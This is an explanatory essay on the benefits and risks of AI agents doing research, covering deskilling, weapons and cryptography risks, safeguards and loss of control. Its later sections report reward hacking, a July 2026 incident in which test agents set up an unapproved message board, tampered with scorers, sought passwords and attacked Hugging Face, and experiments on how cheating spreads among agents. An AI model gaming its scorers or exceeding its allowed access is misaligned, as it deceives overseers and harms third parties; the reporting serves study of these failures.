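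*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, lists the loss of entry-level research jobs and of researchers' skills among the dangers of AI agents. These losses reinforce each other, because young scientists learn to recognise suspicious results by cleaning data, repeating measurements and making mistakes. If agents do that work now, laboratories in 20 years may have few people who can tell whether the agents are right.

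Some skills can be lost without harming science. Statistics textbooks once taught shortcuts for calculating by hand, and the field was no worse off when computers made them unnecessary. Computers do arithmetic the same way every time, and anyone can test the results. But interpreting an experiment takes judgement, so if an agent does it, somebody still needs the skill to evaluate its interpretation.

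The Hastings Center Report article also warns of "responsibility gaps", which arise when research causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose an agent wrongly excludes some patients from an analysis, and doctors then give a harmful dose of a drug. The scientist set the goal but never saw that step. The developer did not know anyone would use the agent for this purpose. The agent cannot lose its job or pay compensation.

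One way to close the gap is to hold the human authors responsible for everything in a paper, as the preprint server's one-year ban does. This gives authors a reason to check the work, but those who cannot follow what an agent did will be taking responsibility for results without knowing whether they are right.

The article adds that scientists may lose the insight and courage to challenge AI or to report wrongdoing. Fraud often comes to light because a junior colleague sees the raw data and speaks up. If agents handle the data, fewer people can notice the fraud.

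### What machines could do better

Supporters of automated science reply that human research already has many of these faults and that machines could correct some of them. A machine can record every step it takes, report experiments that find nothing, and repeat a study as often as anyone wants. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automating the Practice of Science*, which King co-wrote, that automation also reduces bias from experimenters who see what they expect to see. For example, automated data collection on newborn chicks overturned earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns.

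Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, tested a system of AI agents on research with human participants. The agents chose hypotheses in psychology, wrote the experimental plan in advance, recruited 288 people online, analysed the results and wrote three papers. Humans had chosen the broad subjects (visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images) and supplied established tests.

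All three studies found little or nothing. For example, people who were better at remembering what they had seen were not better at mentally rotating shapes. The agents wrote up these results, whereas human scientists often leave such findings unpublished because journals prefer positive ones and negative ones do little for a career. Writing the plan first also makes selective reporting easier to detect, since readers can compare the plan with the paper.

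However, a negative result is useful only if the test could have found an effect. The agents themselves suggested that the tasks might measure differences between individuals too poorly to reveal a link. The second and third papers reused the data from the first, so the project amounts to three analyses of one experiment.

The costs only partly support the argument that automation makes replication cheap. Each project needed about 17 hours of processing and $114 of computing, but the participants cost about $4,500, or roughly 97% of the total for the first study. Automation makes the planning, analysis and writing almost free and saves scientists a great deal of time, but anyone repeating the experiment properly would still have to pay new participants.

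Wehr and colleagues published their data and analysis code, which is more than many human teams do. The system that produced them belongs to Explore Science, which employs several of the paper's authors and keeps the system's workings private. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations but cannot rerun the system.

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built repetition into the method in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*. Their system, Auto-Psych, writes theories of human judgement as computer programs, designs experiments to distinguish between them, and runs the experiments online. They first gave it simulated data from a theory it had not seen, and it reliably found something close to that theory. This check is valuable because nobody knows the right answer when the data come from real people.

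They then ran the whole process three separate times on each of three problems. One was to explain why some sequences of coin flips look more random to people than others, although all sequences of the same length are equally likely. In nine experiments with 359 people, each of the three runs produced a theory that predicted people's choices better than the leading theories in the literature.

That is good evidence that the result was not a fluke. It is weaker than replication by a rival laboratory, because all three runs used the same design and could share its mistakes. The best theory was also hard to understand. It had 17 adjustable quantities for people in general and six more for each person, while the most complex earlier theory had seven general ones and none for individuals. Prystawski and colleagues showed that much of this complexity was necessary for accurate predictions. Musslick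 and colleagues had anticipated that automation could improve prediction while making the explanation harder for people to understand. They consider this acceptable in engineering and applied science, but less so in basic research, where understanding is often the aim.

Both experiments also weaken Crockett's 2024 claim that AI tools could not address some kinds of work, such as research on human thought and behaviour. Agents have now done some of that research. However, they studied real people, and the practice that had worried Crockett and Messeri most was replacing people with simulations.

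### Which harms come from autonomy

Scientists submit thin and sliced-up papers because employers and funders count publications, and AI has made each paper easier to produce. Autonomous AI is not the main cause of the growth in papers. It has also had little to do with the narrowing of topics so far, since most of the AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied used older tools under human direction. C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of that study by a research group at the University of Chicago, attributes the narrowing to local incentives that push scientists to improve what they already know. A ban on AI scientists would leave these incentives in place, but universities could weaken them without a ban, for instance by judging job applicants on their three best papers.

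The responsibility gap would remain even if nobody counted papers, because it arises when people no longer see the steps behind a result. So would errors that spread because every laboratory relies on the same few models. Some training is already being lost, since teams with AI tools include fewer juniors, but the loss would be much greater if agents ran whole projects. Better records would help with all three problems, as long as some people still had the time and skill to read them.

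Machines could do a lot of replication, but the companies and universities that own them gain more from announcing discoveries than from confirming other people's, so somebody would have to pay for replication specifically. At the prices Wehr and colleagues report, $1 million would cover about 215 repeats of an online experiment like theirs, but far fewer experiments with animals or patients.

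## Weapons and other dangerous discoveries

Automated research could lead to weapons or disasters even when its findings are correct. AI systems might discover new means of destruction, or make known ones easier to obtain by guiding people who could not have managed alone. They might also make both happen sooner, so that a danger arrives before anyone has a defence against it. In these cases people cause the harm, but AI systems outside human control might use the same weapons for their own ends.

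Each route needs a different remedy. Scientists can sometimes keep a new discovery secret, but secrecy does little about a weapon that textbooks already describe. The protection against such a weapon is that it is hard to make and the materials are scarce. If the problem is timing, a delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

### The urn of inventions

The best-known argument that discovery itself could ruin civilisation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and they cannot un-invent a technology.

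Nuclear weapons are his main example of luck. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. If anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, some people would sooner or later start destroying cities. A government might ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

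The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That is a lower bar than extinction. The default condition has three features:

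- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who do things that almost everyone opposes.
- States have no reliable way to solve problems among themselves when their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

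| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people can cause devastation | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have reason to use a devastating capability | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out, so that it pays to strike first |
| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
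| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people go ahead in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Scientists have made errors of the Type 0 kind, although the category sounds far-fetched. Before a 1954 nuclear test, American physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with 8 as the upper limit. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

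For Type 1, the danger depends on how many people can use a weapon and what share of them would want to. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the share is one in a million and 50,000 people have the skill to make a weapon. The expected number of attackers is 0.05, so there would probably be none. If an AI system gave the same skill to 500 million people, the expected number would be 500. Automated research could therefore turn a grey ball black without discovering anything new.

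Automation would also speed up the discovery of catastrophic technologies. It would not increase the number that are possible, and it would bring protective inventions sooner too. But Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades to negotiate, as nuclear disarmament has shown. Faster research does not speed up those negotiations.

### Surveillance, global governance and their critics

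Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop technological development, but he thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours holding back particularly dangerous work and developing defences first. Another is to change people's motives, but he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether causing devastation with a future weapon would take one willing person or many thousands.

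That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would classify what each wearer is doing, and officers would look into anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A global authority would have to compel states that refused to take part.

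He concedes that these powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give up power. He gives no overall verdict, but he warns against waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system, since building one takes years and the warning might come only days ahead.

Readers disagree about how far Bostrom endorses mass surveillance. One commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* says he calls it necessary only for a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. That somewhat understates his position, because he also writes that a general ability to cope with Type 1 inventions would require worldwide surveillance in real time. But he says the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he never estimates that probability.

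Another forum post, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The arithmetic above shows that the first point matters less as a weapon gets easier to make. The second doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only about what happens if development continues.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a more damaging point about surveillance in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, universal surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. But his evidence is thin, consisting of a novel and general writing about totalitarianism,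 with no count of actual terrorists.

Ćirković also rejects the idea that invention is a blind draw. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map lines of work and avoid those that lead towards danger. This seems right for many technologies, and AI could help to draw the map. But a good map would also help attackers, so somebody would have to decide who may read it.

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, objects that Bostrom's framing allows only for control from above or no control, and overlooks how scientists govern themselves through training, norms and professional rules. Her main example is from the 1970s, when biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to postpone some experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all kept to the agreement. Participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California then wrote safety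 guidelines that became the basis of regulation in the United States and elsewhere. Sundaram admits that the model has limits, since about 150 molecular biologists attended the conference but only one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare.

Self-regulation worked at Asilomar because only a small profession could do the experiments. If AI lets outsiders do them, the profession's norms will no longer cover everyone who can.

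### What AI adds to biological skill

People most fear that a Type 1 weapon will come from biology, and forecasters expect the risk of an engineered pandemic to rise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting where more than 50 experts discussed the role of AI. Several thought that chatbots make it easier for beginners to get started and that specialised design tools let skilled people attempt more. Others stressed that biology still depends on practical skill and unreliable data. Controlled studies have since tested some of these opinions.

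AI helps beginners a great deal with biology questions and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a team including Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices difficult problems of both kinds, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

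The difference almost disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet, and both attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it.

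The trial is reassuring about beginners in the summer of 2025, but less so than those two percentages suggest. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

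Hands-on skill explains much of the gap between the two studies. A written answer can tell a beginner to keep a sample clean, but doing so takes practice, and noticing that something has gone wrong takes more. People learn this mostly by working next to someone experienced. This barrier may not last, since models can now examine photographs of an experiment and robotic laboratories can do some of the handling. Companies that run experiments for remote customers would then have to check what those customers order.

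The models have also improved a lot since these trials. One participant at the 2025 meeting complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

Much less is known about experts. Sumnima Singh, in *We're Failing to Evaluate How Biologists Could Misuse AI*, points out that most studies look at novices. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence. Its questions cover how to solve practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, so experts could evidently learn from such a model. They also already have the manual skills that the beginners lacked, so the same advice could take them further. But there are far fewer experts than novices, so the expected number who would want to do harm is lower. Policymakers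 would learn more from a trial of experts doing harmless laboratory work than from another trial of novices.

### The cryptography episode

Cryptography became an example of the problem in September 2026, when Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that mathematics done by AI might break much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages. This encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product, or proved that no fast way exists.

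By then, Anthropic had published two attacks discovered with its Claude Mythos Preview model, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that quantum computers should be unable to forge. The model took about 60 hours to find it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

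The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that AI could hardly have become good at this at a better time. Standards bodies are choosing new "post-quantum" methods to replace older ones, so they can drop a weak candidate before anyone depends on it. The exception, he thought, would be if AI undermined all of the hard problems that cryptography relies on, leaving nothing to switch to.

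The findings that alarmed the US government are secret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

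A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The reports of the request rely on unnamed sources, and the NSA disputed them on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

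Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms or announce a pause.

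*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow down. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people trust a cipher because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

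To judge her case, let M be the time needed to replace the weak encryption and R the time until an attacker learns to break it, both counted from the first warning. People are then exposed for M − R, if that is more than zero. If replacement takes five years and attackers need two, the exposure lasts three years. Keeping methods secret makes R longer, and switching faster makes M shorter. A research pause doesn't shorten M, and it lengthens R only if the research would have leaked.

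Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, which supports Goldwasser. But finding a weakness is different from developing it into a working attack. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The argument for a pause is strongest for that last step while the replacements are not yet in place, because a working attack would be well worth stealing and would add little to a warning the government has already given.

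Even a quick switch to new encryption will not protect everything, because a hostile government can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a method. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, information is in danger if the time it must stay secret plus the time the switch takes is longer than the time until an attack is possible. Medical records that must stay private for 20 years are therefore in danger even if the switch takes three years and an attack is ten years away.

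Secrecy also prevents the public from checking what the companies and the government claim. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code, but human experts must examine subtler improvements. Outsiders can do neither while the methods are secret.

### When a discovery helps the defender

Attackers and defenders of software look for the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 of them, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

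usable flaws = 1,000 × p × (1 − p)

If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 90 to use. If better AI raises that share to 50% for both, the number grows to 250. At 99% it falls to about 10, because the defender has missed hardly any. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) similarly suggests that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

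The formula assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, which many cannot do. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The same companies said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of these companies sell the tools defenders would need, but the worry about slow repairs is still sound.

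A discovery favours the defender when the repair is permanent and easy to copy, and when the defender learns of the problem first. HAWK met all these conditions, since nobody was using it yet. Discoveries in biology meet few of them. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices within days, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects a billion people. An attacker can also change a germ after the vaccine exists, though air filters would still work if the germ is airborne.

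Some discoveries that look defensive make war more likely. Bostrom gives the example of a technology that makes it easy to track submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which a navy would see as protection. Each side relies on its submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate, so once they are easy to find, both sides have a reason to attack early. If someone asks an AI system for a better sensor, nothing in the request directs it to consider this risk.

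### Safeguards and their costs

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The experts at the 2025 meeting valued this screening because it catches people when a computer design becomes physical material. It works whichever AI model the customer used. The United States has tied some research funding to buying from suppliers that screen.

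In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening organisations found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to still work. The update took months and cost little, and the researchers shared the details only with people who needed them. The remaining 3% is still a concern, and screening doesn't cover suppliers that don't take part or laboratories with their own synthesis machines. Bostrom would leave synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

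The main drawback of screening is false alarms. Suppose that 10 in a million orders are malicious, and that screening catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Staff then have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders to find the nine. Repeated false alarms from natural microbes led officials to lose trust in BioWatch, an American programme that tests city air for biological weapons.

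Another safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so general improvements raised the score far more than the removal lowered it. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of hacking for itself. The removal also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to test their own systems.

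Removal may work better in biology, where more depends on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of further training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or let them search for it, so an agent with access to the scientific literature would get around much of the protection.

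Companies can also limit who uses a model. OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly but to offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Nobody has published a measurement of how many attacks this prevents. Weaker limits, such as having a public model refuse certain requests, have a poor record. In the study of novices and computer-based biology, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

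The drawbacks of restriction are easier to see. A small hospital is unlikely to be a trusted tester, although it needs better security as much as anyone. Researchers can also lose out, as OpenAI's own staff did when the company restricted their work on Astra in August. And if officials decide in private, nobody can hold them accountable. VandeHei reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public.

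Restricted access also stops working once anyone can download a model of similar ability. In November, Moonshot published the weights (the numbers that define a model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who has them can run the model without supervision and train it further, and Moonshot cannot take them back. The best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so restricting a leading model gives defenders months of extra time rather than years.

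## Loss of control over AI researchers

Screening and restricted access are meant to stop people from misusing AI. They protect much less against an AI system that pursues a goal its developers never intended, because the developers have already given it access. Such an AI researcher might fake results or take computing power without permission. In the worst case, it might prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, which is what most writers mean by loss of control.

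### Why research is hard to delegate safely

Research takes many steps, and a supervisor cannot read them all. Jedlička points out that research rarely consists of isolated problems and usually needs long, sustained reasoning. He also thinks the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and the supervisor picks 50 at random to read. If the agent does something improper in 60 steps, the supervisor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it does so in only one step, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch repeated improper acts than a single one, even though a single act can do serious harm.

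Researchers also have to be resourceful. When one approach fails, a good scientist looks for a way around the obstacle, and developers reward agents for doing the same. But some obstacles are there on purpose. An agent that is right to look for a substitute for a missing dataset should still not try to get into a locked account.

The supervisor also cannot simply judge the result, because outside mathematics, checking a finding may mean repeating an experiment that took months. A surprising answer is not a reliable warning sign either, since people do research to learn things they didn't expect.

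Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, distinguish three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that people set; at the middle level, it adapts to changes in its environment; and at the highest, it develops its own objectives. They argue that no AI should work at the highest level without responsible human oversight. King's level 5, at which an AI scientist finds its own important problems, comes close to that level. But choosing a question is different from choosing what to value, and a biologist who picks her own projects can still share her employer's aim of curing disease. However, a supervisor who sees an AI scientist take up an odd question may be unable to tell whether it is pursuing a promising idea or a different purpose.

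### From trial and error to unintended objectives

In his essay on PASTA, Karnofsky explains how such a purpose could arise without anyone putting it there. He starts with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its moves were random at first, but after each game the training process slightly adjusted the connections in its neural network so that it got better at predicting which positions lead to a win. It became very good at chess, but anyone who looks inside it finds a vast set of numbers and no rule such as "control the centre".

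An AI researcher could in principle learn the same way. It would take actions such as downloading papers and designing experiments, and human judges would score how much its work sped up science. Karnofsky calls this wildly impractical. He expects developers to train different systems for different jobs, including judging. One judge might find errors in papers, for instance, and another might recognise original ideas. AI judges make training cheaper, but an AI researcher can then earn a high score by exploiting the judges' mistakes.

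From there, the argument reaches a loss of control in five steps:

1. Developers train AI researchers by trial and error, without specifying how they should think.
2. The training scores match the developers' aim only imperfectly.
3. Training gives the systems lasting objectives that fit the scores but differ from the aim.
4. Nobody notices the difference in time.
5. The systems are capable enough to get their way when people object.

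Today's models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them some grasp of what people want, though not necessarily a tendency to act on it. Developers then train them by trial and error, using scores that are often imperfect. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in the score. *Countdown-Code*, a paper that offers a small environment for studying the problem, defines it as over-optimising a proxy (a measurable stand-in) without really solving the task. For example, a model might write a program that prints the answers a test expects instead of working them out.

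The step to lasting objectives is an assumption, and Karnofsky gives three examples of how it could come true. Training might work too well, so that a system rewarded for advancing science takes every opportunity to do so, up to filling the galaxy with settlements devoted to research. Developers might instead train systems to make money or gain power, with research as one way of doing that, and the systems might end up seeking power and resources above all. Or the objective might arise by accident. If a system gets a high score whenever its work brings it control of more electricity, because successful technology often has that effect, it might come to seek electricity for its own sake.

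In the electricity example, nobody could spot the fault by looking at results, because a system that aims at electricity behaves exactly like one that aims at good research as long as good research is the only way to get more electricity. The difference appears only when the system is powerful enough to get electricity some other way. Karnofsky compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who often care more about status or enjoyment.

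The comparison shows that such a thing can happen, but one case is weak evidence of how often it will. Training might instead produce habits that work in familiar situations but serve no overall aim. A system like that could still do damage, but it would have no plan that correction would disrupt. Karnofsky introduces each of his examples with "perhaps" and claims only that they are possible.

Whether people would notice in time depends on how well they can see what a system is doing. When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, researchers had only begun to interpret the numbers inside neural networks. Many models now write out their reasoning, which people and other programs can read. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

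The last assumption is that AI researchers would be capable enough for people to lose control of them. Karnofsky suggests that they might outsmart or outnumber people, break into critical systems or develop more powerful weapons. Alternatively, systems with different goals might fight one another while people controlled only some of them. An AI researcher would have an advantage here over, say, an AI translator, because its job is to invent things.

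### When AI researchers work on AI

An unreliable AI researcher can produce bad work in any field, but one that works on AI can also affect its own successors, because it may choose their training data or write the code that scores them. It can do this damage without any bad intention. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents built on three leading models tried to improve code step by step. It measures a failure in which an agent raises an easily computed quality score while the code gets no better, or even gets worse, under realistic conditions. A company that lets agents tune its training software could therefore end up with worse software even as the scores rise.

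Faults can also build up over generations. Suppose each generation of AI researchers has a 5% chance of acquiring an unintended objective, which it then passes on. The chance that the original objective survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people check every generation and catch four out of five faults, the chance rises to about 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people need time to check each generation. They would have much less time if research sped up and ten generations took two years instead of 20.

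Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that self-improving AI could take progress from "merely fast to uncontrollable". He adds that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would do the company too much harm.

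Outsiders have trouble judging how close this is. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from automated research by Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR based that review on extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before did become public (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

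### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked a real company. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

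Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board without OpenAI's approval. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

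The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they joined. The most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. By then they already had a cheat that worked across the tasks. But they wrongly expected the scorer to fail any agent that had clearly cheated, so they put days of work into making the cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

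A laboratory would want its AI researchers to be persistent and to work as a team. The investigators call the main model involved, which was internal to OpenAI, the "highly-persistent internal model". In this incident the agents worked for the score instead of the task, as one would expect from the early steps of Karnofsky's argument. The incident is much weaker evidence for his later steps. Agents did seek passwords and shared computers, but apparently to get a better score, and the investigators do not describe any lasting objective beyond that.

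Nobody has yet established how far training caused the behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents that did so scored better, training would have reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent inquiries into this kind of question. METR's own investigation covered only how the agents behaved and reasoned, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

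Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about the number of agents, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents already inclined to cheat more than it led others to start. That could also explain why there is no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

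### How cheating spreads

Experiments can separate agents that would have cheated anyway from agents that learned to cheat from others. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents could stay honest by submitting a correct program and accepting the failure, or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

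Some agents worked alone and others in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives the results for one OpenAI model.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

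The 33% was due to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who did not get it.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works on the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

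Agents also kept cheating when given a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again after seeing a cheat accepted, while 32% of those that started with an empty record cheated. The effect nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This is encouraging because laboratories can restart agents between projects.

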